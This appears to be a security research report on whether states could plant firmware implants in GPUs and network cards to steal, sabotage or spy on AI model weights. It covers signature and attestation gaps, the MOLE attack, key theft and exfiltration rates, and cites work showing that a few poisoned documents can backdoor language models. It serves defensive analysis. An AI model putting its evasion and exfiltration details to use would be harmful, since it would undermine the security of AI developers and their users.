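The table omits the most famous report of tampered servers because no one has produced the evidence needed to confirm it. In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards for the American server maker Supermicro during production. They cited 17 unnamed sources and wrote that the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly worked through the BMC. If the report were correct, the attack would have used added hardware, like some products in the NSA's catalogue, and not only altered firmware.

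Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail. Apple suggested that the reporters might have confused it with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. The US Department of Homeland Security and the NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test its motherboards and announced in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware.

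Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021 with more sources, some of them named. Supermicro rejected that one too. Neither article led to the public release of a chip, an altered motherboard or a technical analysis that other researchers could check.

The lack of physical evidence counts heavily against the original claim. Firmware can be erased, but a chip stays on the board until someone removes it, and the report described an operation that reached many companies. One might expect at least one owner to have kept a board and shown it to an independent laboratory. Government secrecy could explain some of the silence, but the story is still unconfirmed, so an estimate of how often such attacks happen should not include it.

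### GPUs and network cards

None of the cases in the table involves GPU or NIC firmware. trulycrisp describes storage drives as one of the few types of component in which researchers have found firmware implants in real use, and gives motherboards and BMCs as the others. The best-known cases as of October 2026 therefore don't include accelerators or network cards. Someone may still have found an implant in one, because neither trulycrisp's short list nor the table comes from an exhaustive search.

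None of the nearest examples fully qualifies. Triulzi's network card backdoor was a demonstration, and the CIA's Sonic Screwdriver did not stay in the victim's machine. iLOBleed ran on a controller with its own network connection, but the controller's firmware is separate from that of the network card carrying the server's main traffic.

Moore raises the possibility of an attack that starts from a NIC, but does not describe a victim. A BMC regularly requests information from the NIC, the power supply and the GPU about themselves over an internal management connection, and in his account nothing on that connection verifies which device is replying. A compromised NIC could send a malformed reply to exploit a flaw in the BMC.

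### How much does the count miss?

Which implants have been found depends heavily on who was looking. In 2018 ESET advertised that no other major maker of security software for ordinary computers offered a scanner for UEFI firmware. Kaspersky also developed one and then found three of the four motherboard implants in the table. Motherboards may well be a favourite target, but they are also the component these two companies had learned to examine.

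The number of implants found also depends on where scanners run. Kaspersky can report only on computers that run its software, and the US government barred its agencies from using that software in 2017, so an implant on an American government computer would have to be found some other way. Victims may also keep a discovery secret, especially intelligence agencies or companies with nervous customers.

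Finding one implant does not always help investigators find the next. The NCSC did not publish file fingerprints for RayInitiator because every copy was specific to its victim. Cisco released updated software that checks the start-up firmware of the affected models, removes the implant if present and leaves a log file. Cisco asked customers with that file to get in touch, so it may know of many more cases than the public does.

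Only so much can stay hidden, because an implant has to do something useful, and this leaves other traces. CISA noticed FIRESTARTER from its network connections. LoJax and the Equation Group's module were discovered through their installation tools. The more machines an attacker infects, the more likely it is that a crash, a strange connection or a leftover file will start an investigation.

Suppose that each infected device has the same small chance, *p*, of leading to a public report, independently of the others. The chance that *N* infected devices produce no report is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. No one has measured *p*, so the values below are assumptions.

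| Infected devices | Chance of no report if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no report if *p* is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

On these assumptions, a complete absence of reports would be good evidence against thousands of infections spread among many owners, but almost no evidence about whether an attacker had infected ten devices. A selective campaign like the Equation Group's could easily go unnoticed, while routine use by criminals probably could not.

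The independence assumption fits a large AI cluster poorly. If one company owned 5,000 infected GPUs and never examined their firmware, all of them might go unnoticed. In such cases, the number of separate owners who check their devices matters more than the number of devices. The calculation also treats every attacker as equally careful, although a state that wants to keep its tool secret will choose targets where *p* is low.

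### Do attackers prefer weak checks and wide reach?

The server and firewall cases suggest that attackers alter firmware where nothing properly checks it. iLOBleed infected controllers without a hardware root of trust, and RayInitiator appeared only on firewalls without Secure Boot. The firewall case is more informative because newer models with Secure Boot had the same software flaws. When the group attacked those models, it kept its malware in the operating system, even though a power cut would remove it.

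Investigators may be missing better implants on better-protected devices, but this explanation is less convincing for the Cisco firewalls. CISA said that Secure Boot on the newer models would detect the change that RayInitiator makes, so this implant should be easier to notice there than on the older models. The attackers would have needed another way to alter the firmware on the newer models, and FIRESTARTER was apparently enough for their purposes.

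How much access a component gives an attacker also seems to matter. A BMC controls an entire server, a firewall handles the traffic of a whole network, and motherboard firmware runs before any operating system. Each gives an attacker more access than most single components would. The hard-drive module is a partial exception. It reached only one computer at a time, but almost every computer of the period had a drive from one of a few makers.

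The evidence for this second preference is weaker, because defenders also pay more attention to components with wide reach and so are more likely to find implants in them. To separate attackers' preference from defenders' attention, researchers would have to examine NICs, GPUs and drives as often as they now examine motherboards, and publish the results even when they found nothing.

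## How do GPU and network-card firmware compare with the hard drives of 2010?

A current NVIDIA GPU or network card is much harder to infect than a 2010 hard drive, because it checks signatures on its firmware. The drives that the Equation Group attacked accepted altered firmware from anyone who could send them the right commands. An attacker who defeated the checks on a network card would control a device with its own connection to other machines, which no drive had. A GPU would be a worse hiding place than a drive, because the server reloads much of the GPU's firmware at every start.

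The table compares the Western Digital drive that trulycrisp tested with two NVIDIA products for AI servers, the H100 GPU and the ConnectX-7 NIC. NVIDIA has released successors to both, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed independent study of the H100.

| | Hard drive, 2010 | H100 GPU | ConnectX-7 NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | None that stopped the Equation Group | At every start | On updates and at start-up, on secured cards |
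| Protection against rollback | None known | Some; how strictly the GPU enforces it is unclear | List of forbidden versions |
| Reading or attesting firmware | Factory commands could copy it, but the suspect firmware supplied the copy | Signed report | Signed report |
| Number of variants | Many families and versions from several makers | Few; one cluster may use a single model | Few; one firmware release serves several models |
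| Access to host memory | Normally only through the computer's disk controller | Direct, unless the server restricts it | Direct, unless the server restricts it |
| Access to a network | None | No outside connection of its own | Direct |
| Writable storage | Hidden System Area, with room for items of up to 33.5 megabytes | Small memory chip for start-up firmware and settings | Flash chip, closed to direct writing on secured cards |

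### Inside an NVIDIA GPU

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, describe the three microcontrollers that matter most for security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware at start-up. The GPU System Processor (GSP) then sets up the GPU and manages its resources. SEC2 supports confidential computing, a mode in which the main processor and the GPU hide a customer's data from the server's operating system and administrators.

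On an H100, the firmware starts in this order:

1. A separate Microchip controller, if the server has one, checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own read-only code checks it as well.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the server's main processor, puts two firmware images for the GSP in ordinary memory. It tells the FSP where to find the first one and supplies a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature.
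3. The FSP copies the first image, checks its signature and starts it.
4. The program in that image copies the second, main image into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

Both checks come after the image is copied from the server's memory. If the GPU checked the image before then, malware on the server could swap it between the check and the copy.

Malware that controls the server can therefore send the GPU altered firmware, but the GPU should reject it. The same control over a computer was enough to rewrite a 2010 drive's firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware prevents any change to it between loading and the next reset. (Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is the next.) The hardware protection would block the kind of alteration in memory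 that Zaddach and colleagues warned about in hard drives. However, this is NVIDIA's own claim, and an attacker who found a flaw might still misuse the genuine code without changing it.

The previous generation, Ampere, also verified its firmware, but the driver had to extract code from the GPU's start-up firmware and guide two microcontrollers through several stages. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell replaced this with a single exchange of messages between the driver and the FSP. With fewer stages, there are fewer places for a mistake that an attacker could exploit.

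Protection against rollback is harder to judge. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its confidential computing features that they cannot go back from version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware to version 1.7.1 or earlier, because NVIDIA does not support the downgrade. This could mean that the hardware refuses the older version, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. An attacker would be prevented from rolling the firmware back only if the hardware refuses the older version.

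The H100 can also report what it is running. It combines a secret fixed in the chip with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs the report. The report contains 64 hashes, each of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The customer's software confirms that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published values. An implant that changed any measured component would cause a mismatch. To stay hidden, it would have to run before the measurements or get its own hash added to NVIDIA's published values.

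### Inside a ConnectX network card

From the ConnectX-4 onwards, NVIDIA's network cards can verify new firmware themselves. On older cards, the update tool on the server checked the firmware and wrote it directly to the card's flash chip, as NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* explains. An attacker could have avoided that check by using a different tool, much as the Equation Group used its own tool to write to the System Area. Cards with secure firmware disable direct access to the flash chip. They also check that a new image is for the same model, that it is secure firmware, and that its version is not on a list of forbidden ones.

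The list blocks rollback only to versions that someone has added to it. The file format can hold up to 32 forbidden versions and a minimum allowed version. In NVIDIA's example the minimum is zero, which presumably sets no limit.

Some cards have weaker protection than others. NVIDIA says that certain security settings still permit the older update method, which doesn't require a signed image. The ConnectX-7 release notes list secure boot by model, such as for a board that NVIDIA supplies for its GB200 systems, so a buyer has to check the exact model. Customers can also replace the public keys in an image and sign the firmware themselves. This lets a cloud company control what its cards will run, but an attacker could then sign malicious firmware by stealing the company's private key instead of NVIDIA's.

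NVIDIA's attestation documents divide the ConnectX-7's firmware into stages but do not describe the microcontrollers that run them. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates*, a hardware root of trust and a small amount of privileged code create new certificates when the card starts. The certificates contain hashes of the hardware configuration, of the first code that an update can change, and of the main firmware. NVIDIA installs an earlier certificate in write-protected memory during production, and this certificate ties the new ones to the individual card.

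NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists what the card's signed report covers, including each stage of the start-up code, the main firmware and the chip's security settings. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can request this report. According to NVIDIA's release notes for the ConnectX-7, only secure cards with production certificates support the feature. If the BMC also checks the report, an attacker who controls the BMC could tell the owner that an infected card had passed. Having another computer check the signed report would avoid this, because the BMC cannot forge the card's signature.

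### What an implant could reach

The newer devices are better for the defender on every point compared so far, but they look worse on memory and network access.

A 2010 drive normally exchanged data with the computer through a disk controller, which chose where in memory the data went. Zaddach and colleagues warned about direct access to memory, but a malicious drive could do harm mainly by changing the data it returned. GPUs and network cards connect through PCI Express and can read and write the server's memory themselves. On secure network cards, NVIDIA blocks a debugging command named for reading host memory, which suggests that the card's firmware can do this. An implant could use that access to look for passwords or encryption keys, or to change the running operating system.

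The server's IOMMU can confine each device to its own region of memory, and confidential computing adds encryption. In the system Gu and colleagues tested, the GPU could not read the customer's private memory, and data passed between the two through a shared area, mostly encrypted. But this protection depends on the main processor. An attacker who breaks into the customer's protected virtual machine can control the GPU from there without a firmware implant.

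The network card has the clearest advantage over a hard drive for an implant because it can send network traffic directly. The Equation Group's drive module depended on malware in Windows to communicate with its operators, and Zaddach and colleagues had to get data out through a web forum. A network-card implant could in principle add its own traffic to the card's, and the server's security software would not detect it, though monitoring equipment elsewhere on the network could. In many AI servers, the fastest cards are on an internal network with no route to the internet, so an implant there might need a second infected machine to pass the data on.

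A GPU has no such connection to the outside. It can exchange data with other GPUs in the server, and the BMC can reach it through a management interface. To send anything to an attacker, an implant in a GPU would need help from another device or from software on the server.

A GPU also has less space than a hard drive for an implant that can survive a reinstallation. The main GSP firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver, as a file on the server's disk, and the GPU loads it at each start. Even if an attacker got the GPU to accept an altered copy, reinstalling the operating system and driver would delete it. To survive, an implant would need to be in the start-up firmware on the GPU's own memory chip. This chip has far less space than a hard drive's System Area, so it could hold a small implant but not a collection of stolen files.

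An attacker might instead change the GPU's stored settings, which could weaken its protection without any unauthorised code. The Linux kernel documentation describes a way to read and modify options such as confidential computing and memory error correction, and the new values persist after a restart. A customer who asks for an attestation report before sending data to the GPU might notice the change.

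### What outsiders cannot check

Gu and colleagues could not observe the GPU's microcontrollers running, because NVIDIA does not publish the firmware's source code. Instead, they modified the public parts of NVIDIA's driver, recorded its messages to the GPU, and compared these with NVIDIA's patents and talks. These sources did not always agree. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP produces attestation reports, but according to the patents, SEC2 does. The researchers suggested that NVIDIA had moved this function between the two as its designs changed.

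Accounts of the Blackwell generation also differ. The Linux documentation describes a start-up process that does not involve SEC2, but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver for starting the GSP through SEC2, beginning with Blackwell. Both accounts can be right if the hardware supports two methods, but an outsider cannot tell which one a particular GPU uses.

A more serious gap is that the Linux documentation does not describe how the FSP verifies the public key. The driver sends the key along with the signature. If the FSP only checked the signature against that key, an attacker could pass the check by sending a different key and a matching signature. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something it already trusts, perhaps a fingerprint fixed in the chip, and the security of everything after this step depends on that comparison.

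Gu and colleagues tested the H100 from outside with a program that tried to read every control register (a location that holds a setting or status value) in a 16-megabyte region. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value. With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 0.19 per cent returned an error code, leaving 1,042 locations that still returned a value. This is good evidence that the GPU blocks most access from the server. The researchers could not say what the remaining locations did, and asked NVIDIA why they needed to stay open.

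They also found that the driver and the GSP encrypted the contents of their messages but left some of the surrounding information readable. An attacker on the server could follow these exchanges and possibly reorder or repeat commands. These weaknesses do not let anyone install firmware, but they show that outside researchers can find problems in a system with strong signature checks.

NVIDIA vouches for the identity of its network devices and also supplies the reference values that attestation compares their firmware with. An owner can therefore use a matching report to confirm that a card runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but not to find out whether that firmware contains a flaw or a backdoor.

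NVIDIA's reference files for the ConnectX-7 leave out the chip's security settings, so an owner has to find the correct values another way. The reports also do not yet include whether someone has used a debug token, a file that unlocks restricted functions for customer support. NVIDIA plans to add this in a future version. Until then, a card could presumably show the correct firmware hashes while some of its restrictions were off.

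### MOLE: malicious firmware in Arm Mali GPUs

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the best public demonstration of malicious GPU firmware, but it attacked Arm's Mali GPUs, which are used mostly in phones and other small devices, not as AI accelerators. Each Mali GPU has a microcontroller that schedules its work. The operating system loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file, and the GPU did not check a signature.

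The researchers wanted to defeat a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected area where a program can handle data that even the operating system must not see. Confidential computing relies on TEEs too. Several research systems for Arm GPUs keep the TEE small by leaving most of the GPU's driver outside it. The data stay encrypted while the driver handles them, and the TEE then decrypts them into memory that only the GPU can use.

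Lu and colleagues first altered the microcontroller's firmware to write a recognisable value to ordinary memory after a reset. The value appeared, which showed that the GPU had run the altered code. They then used the same method to write to memory that the TEE was supposed to protect. Finally, they made their code run whenever a program submitted a task to the GPU. In the full attack, the malicious firmware waits until the TEE has decrypted the data and then reads it directly.

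*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that MOLE could copy protected data at over 40 megabytes per second without noticeably slowing the GPU. MOLE could also change an AI model's results, for example by making it misclassify an image, while everything appeared normal to the user.

The attacker in this scenario already controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. On a computer without a TEE, such an attacker can usually read the data without touching the GPU's firmware, so MOLE is most useful to an attacker where the owner relies on a TEE to protect data from the operating system. Unlike a hard-drive implant, MOLE does not persist inside the device. The altered firmware is a file on the computer, and a clean installation would replace it.

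An H100 also receives its GSP firmware from a driver that an attacker may control, but the FSP checks the signature before the firmware runs. MOLE's method does not bypass that check, so the result does not apply to GPUs that verify signatures properly. Lu and colleagues themselves noted that one of NVIDIA's microcontrollers verifies firmware and that AMD does not allow modified firmware on its equivalent. Hasan's statement that the attack affects "cloud accelerators" goes beyond what the experiments on Mali GPUs support.

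MOLE is more informative about whether malicious firmware in a GPU's management processor could reach the model weights. On the Mali GPU, the microcontroller could read protected data. The H100's GSP probably can as well. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers in which the GSP moved data into or out of the GPU's protected memory for the driver, encrypting or decrypting it in the process. An attacker who got past the signature check would have good reason to try to reach all of that memory, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether the GSP can.

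### FAARM: a proposed fix

Hasan's proposal, FAARM, would add the firmware signature check that Mali GPUs lack. The maker would sign each firmware image together with its version number. The operating system would still fetch the file, but would have to hand it to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor would check the signature, reject any version no newer than the last one accepted, write the image to the microcontroller's memory and lock that memory against changes. Because one trusted program would carry out these steps in sequence, an attacker could not replace the image after the check.

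In Hasan's tests, FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 attempts to load outdated firmware. Checking the firmware took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and locking it took another 0.22. But Hasan ran the tests in Google Colab, an online programming service, with ordinary software in place of the secure monitor and the GPU. The tests show that the logic works, but not whether a real Mali GPU can lock its firmware this way or how long the process would take on one.

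Lu and colleagues had pointed out that bringing the firmware-related code into the trusted part would undo much of the benefit of keeping the TEE small, because that code comes to about 60,000 lines, against about 5,000 for a small TEE. FAARM avoids some of this added code by putting only the code that checks and loads the firmware image in the trusted part. The firmware itself must still be free of serious flaws, which a signature can't guarantee, and users can't examine Arm's firmware because it is closed source.

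### How signing can fail

An attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw in the check itself, as Schlarp did with his desk light. A flaw in a chip's read-only start-up code is worse, because no update can fix it. In 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin published such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console. Anyone with physical access to the console could use it to run unsigned code, and NVIDIA could not repair the chips it had already sold. The FSP also starts from read-only code, so a similar flaw there would be very useful to an attacker.

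Physical access gives an attacker other options. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which an attacker may remove the GPU or try to write new firmware to it, but not open the chip's package to reach the connections inside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, lists the exclusion of physical attacks as a gap in commercial accelerators. A state that intercepted GPUs in transit would have the time and equipment to open the package, although Gu and colleagues note a high risk of destroying the chip.

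An attacker who obtains the maker's private key can sign malicious firmware that the device will accept as genuine. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys that it used to sign firmware for dozens of products. A maker can revoke a stolen key only on devices that receive the revocation, so those that are switched off or never updated will still accept firmware signed with that key.

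Third, an attacker could change the firmware before the maker signs it. Russian spies did this with ordinary software in 2020 by inserting a backdoor into a network-management program from SolarWinds. The company signed the program and sent it to thousands of customers as a normal update. A state could also compel a maker to cooperate, or place an agent among its staff. Neither signature checks nor attestation would reveal the change, because the malicious version would be the official one.

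None of these failures is easy to cause in a current data-centre GPU, and no one has publicly shown any of them on an H100. The Equation Group needed a detailed understanding of many drives. Because modern GPUs require signed firmware, an attacker needs a similar understanding of the GPU and also a rare flaw, a signing key or access to the maker.

### What the 2022 NVIDIA theft exposed

In February 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. NVIDIA confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information. The group published part of the data, including source code for DLSS, NVIDIA's software for improving the images in video games.

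The leak also included two expired certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. GPUs do not use these certificates to verify firmware, so having them would not let an attacker install an implant in a GPU. They could help an attacker gain control of a Windows computer, but AI servers normally run Linux.

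No public evidence shows that Lapsus$ obtained the private keys for GPU or NIC firmware. The group had an obvious reason to mention them if it had, because it was demanding that NVIDIA remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. But nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm exactly what the group took.

The lasting risk may come from the technical documents. Lapsus$ said it had schematics, firmware and material on Falcon, the family of microcontrollers in older NVIDIA GPUs. Such files could save an attacker months of reverse engineering and make flaws easier to find. NVIDIA announced the Hopper generation a month later, so the stolen data may have included work on the H100. If so, the theft would have made the H100 easier to study, but it would not have broken the GPU's signature check.

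### One implant for many devices

The Equation Group had to support twelve categories of drive by 2013 and still could not reach every computer. By contrast, an AI cluster operator tends to buy thousands of identical servers and keep them on the same firmware version, because differences between machines make a large training run harder to manage. NIC firmware also covers several products at once, with a single ConnectX-7 release supporting a range of card models.

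A uniform GPU cluster gives an attacker a much better return on one working implant. In the middle estimate for the Equation Group's module, $5 million spread over ten victims came to $500,000 per computer. The same sum spread over 10,000 GPUs would be $500 per GPU. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's gain, because many of those GPUs may hold copies of the same model and a thief needs only one copy. But that copy may be split across several GPUs. The H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights would occupy at least 13 of them, and on a uniform cluster one implant would work on all 13.

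Testing would be easier because the attacker would have only one GPU model and perhaps one firmware version to get right, but the GPUs for testing would be expensive. Mistakes would also show up faster. If an implant crashed one device in a thousand each month, an attacker with ten infected drives would probably never see a failure, while 10,000 infected GPUs would produce about ten failures a month. Large clusters have frequent hardware faults, so the owner might replace those GPUs without investigating why they failed.

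Uniformity also helps the defender. If every GPU should return the same firmware hashes, one that returns a different hash is easy to spot. Once an investigator finds an implant in one device, the owner knows what to look for in the rest, and a single update may fix them all. With the mixed drives of 2010, an investigator would have needed a clean reference copy of the firmware for each model and version.

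Thiergart and colleagues recommend a diverse supply base "where feasible", which would stop one implant from reaching everything. This is difficult for accelerators because few companies make them, and software written for one maker's chips often needs substantial changes to run on another's. A mixed cluster would also give an attacker more kinds of firmware to search for flaws.

How much a uniform fleet helps defenders depends on how the implant gets in. If an attacker infects devices one at a time, the infected devices will differ from the rest. But if the attacker gets malicious code into the maker's signed release, every device will return the same hashes, all matching the official values, so comparing hashes won't reveal the implant.

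## Would a state attack accelerator firmware when easier routes exist?

Some state will probably try to attack accelerator or NIC firmware, but probably not as its first method of stealing model weights. A thief can usually get the weights more easily through stolen passwords, insiders or ordinary software flaws. A firmware implant makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay in a cluster for years, faces unusually strong software defences, or can pressure the company that makes the chips.

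### The argument from precedent

The historical record suggests an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. States have paid for device-firmware implants before.
2. AI clusters are worth more to those states than most of their past targets.
3. Accelerator firmware offers an attacker similar advantages to hard-drive firmware.
4. Some state will therefore try to put an implant in accelerator firmware.

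Strong evidence shows that states have funded firmware implants. The NSA very likely developed one for hard drives, and investigators have linked motherboard implants to Russian and Chinese groups. RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights, cites press accounts that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants. Those implants were both physical and digital, and most were probably ordinary software. The figures therefore show that the agencies were willing to fund lasting access, but not that they preferred to get it through firmware.

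The claim about value is plausible for the leading AI companies. According to RAND, training cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would avoid that cost and could run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. But many clusters run models that anyone can download, and a state would gain nothing by stealing those weights.

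Stolen weights also lose value quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a rival could match a stolen model with a quarter of the original computing power after 16 months. A state that spent three years developing an implant would therefore want it to work on future models, not just the one that prompted the project.

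The weakest premise is that accelerator firmware offers an attacker advantages similar to those of hard-drive firmware. The Equation Group's implant was useful mainly because it survived a disk wipe, but a thief who has already copied the weights no longer needs access to the cluster. A GPU is also a worse place to hide an implant than a drive. A NIC is more like a drive, and is better in one respect because it has its own network connection.

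Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on whether "try" means researching the firmware or placing an implant in a working cluster. RAND assumes that one of the most capable states could spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation. The middle estimate for the Equation Group's module, about $5 million, is 0.5% of that. A modern GPU would probably cost more to attack, but a state with that budget could study its firmware while also pursuing easier methods. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect research but weaker reason to expect an implant in a working cluster, and it doesn't show that an implant would succeed.

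### Which device suits which aim?

A state might want to steal a model's weights, sabotage its training or outputs, or watch an AI company for a long time. The best device to attack is different for each aim.

| Aim | Most suitable device | Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | NIC | Weights often cross it on the way to or from storage, and it can send data itself | Sending out a very large file unnoticed |
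| Sabotaging training or outputs | GPU | It performs the calculations | Developers track the results closely |
| Lasting observation | NIC or BMC | Both have network connections, and an implant in either could survive a reinstallation of the server's software | Encryption can hide traffic from the NIC, and the BMC normally handles no model data |

Encryption can change the best way to steal model weights. If the weights cross the network encrypted, a NIC implant would collect only scrambled data. The GPU needs the weights unencrypted to compute with them, so an attacker would have to get an implant into the GPU or steal the encryption key. A GPU implant would also need another device to send the weights out.

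### How long would it take to send the weights out?

Frontier models can take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND. Sending a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *B* bits per second takes 8*S*/*B* seconds. For one terabyte (a trillion bytes), the times are as follows.

| Speed out of the cluster | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
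| 40 MB/s (320 Mbit/s) | 7 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |

MOLE copied data at roughly 40 megabytes per second, but only inside one device. To steal weights at that speed, an attacker would also need to send 320 megabits per second out of the cluster without raising an alarm. An implant that could send only 1 megabit per second undetected would need three months to send the weights, however quickly it could read the GPU's memory.

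Infecting more devices would not help if all their traffic left through the same restricted exit. A thief could instead shrink the file through quantization, which reduces the precision of the model's weights. Developers often do this to save memory, and Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Halving the bits per weight would cut the 93 days to about 46, but the attacker would need somewhere to do the conversion.

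A slow theft is harder still during training, because the weights keep changing. Pieces copied in different weeks would come from different versions of the model and might not work together. The attacker would do better to copy a saved version or a finished model that the company was running for customers. Even then, the company might replace the model or the infected hardware before the transfer finished.

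Stealing an encryption key is much faster than stealing the weights. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second to send. RAND makes a similar point about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Many experts consider these attacks too slow to steal a whole model, but they could reveal a key that unlocks one. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup would only need the implant to steal the key.

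### Could an implant sabotage a model?

Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories describe several ways to harm an AI system without stealing it. An attacker could slow it down, make it less accurate or accessible, or flood its users with false alarms. A GPU implant could in principle slow some chips or make them crash more often, which the owner might mistake for ordinary hardware faults.

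Making a model give wrong answers would be harder to hide. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that developers regularly save copies of a model during training and record its error at each stage. If someone adds random changes to the weights, the error rises sharply and the developers can see when it happened. A GPU implant that corrupted many calculations could cause a similar rise.

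Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for an attacker who wants to plant hidden behaviour in a model. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, or weights. Anyone can put documents on the public internet, so this method may need no access to the AI company. But the attacker cannot be sure the documents will survive the company's filters or have the intended effect. An insider who can alter the data for the later stages of training has more control. Firmware offers no obvious advantage here, because an implant in a GPU would have to determine which weights to change and how.

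Slowing a rival's training is a more natural use for firmware attacks. Banerjee and Aarne don't study attacks on training infrastructure, but they consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense AI race between the United States and China. They also think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI models until AI becomes more important to weapons and critical infrastructure.

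Stuxnet, the best-known precedent for this kind of sabotage, altered the programs in the industrial controllers that ran Iran's centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. It shows that states will attack through a device's controller when they want physical damage. But Stuxnet got into the plant by simpler means. According to press reports that RAND cites, the operation used front companies, attacked five suppliers and relied on a mechanic to bring in the malware on a USB device.

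### Is firmware a good place for long-term observation?

A firmware implant is better suited to long-term observation than to theft, because the attacker keeps benefiting for as long as the implant stays in place. The implant could help the attacker return after a clean-up, find out when a new model was ready and steal later versions. Observation would also need much less bandwidth than theft. A connection of 1 megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words of plain English every second, so an implant could send out selected user questions and model answers without much traffic.

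An intelligence service might value the questions users send to a model more than the model's weights if those users worked for a foreign government. The questions pass through the GPU in readable form, even when the customer encrypts them on the way to the server. But a spy who has broken into the software that receives users' requests can collect the questions without attacking the GPU.

A spy who wants a company's research ideas would do better to infect a researcher's laptop than an accelerator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the techniques for building better models exist in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. The security experts they consulted rated human-intelligence methods, such as recruiting staff, as highly feasible for every type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. An employee can describe an important technique in a short conversation.

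### Why easier routes usually come first

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get at model weights, and most don't involve hardware. They include bribery and exploiting passwords that employees have exposed by accident, poorly secured backups, or flaws in AI software. Lapsus$, the criminal group that broke into NVIDIA in 2022, included teenagers and got into several large technology companies by tricking employees and taking over phone numbers. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An attacker can recruit an insider under a false identity, for example by posing as a campaigner to an employee who thinks AI companies should be more open.

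The known leaks of advanced models also involved simple methods rather than implants. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time became public. In 2023, someone leaked Meta's LLaMA after the company had given researchers access to it. Mistral, a French AI company, said in 2024 that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. These leaks were not espionage operations, though, and a state that stole weights would have good reason to hide its method.

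Even an attacker who wants to exploit the GPU may not need to change its firmware. RAND notes that researchers keep finding serious flaws in GPU drivers, the software that runs on the server and controls the GPU. It also cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory. The flaw affected GPUs from several makers, though not NVIDIA's. An attacker could use such a flaw to steal data without getting past the firmware's signature check.

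An even bigger problem for the precedent argument is that by the time attackers can try to install an implant, they can often copy the weights without one. The Equation Group's operators needed control of a computer before they could rewrite its drive's firmware. An attacker who wants to send malicious firmware to a GPU through its server must likewise control that server first, and the server normally reads the weights from storage and loads them into the GPU.

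The known implants fit this order. The Equation Group first surveyed its victims with ordinary malware. Both it and the group behind MosaicRegressor seem to have altered firmware on very few of their victims' computers. If attackers treat AI companies the same way, they will install firmware implants late in an operation, after an ordinary break-in has succeeded. But a state might save such a tool for victims like an AI company with valuable models, so past selectiveness does not mean that leading AI companies are safe.

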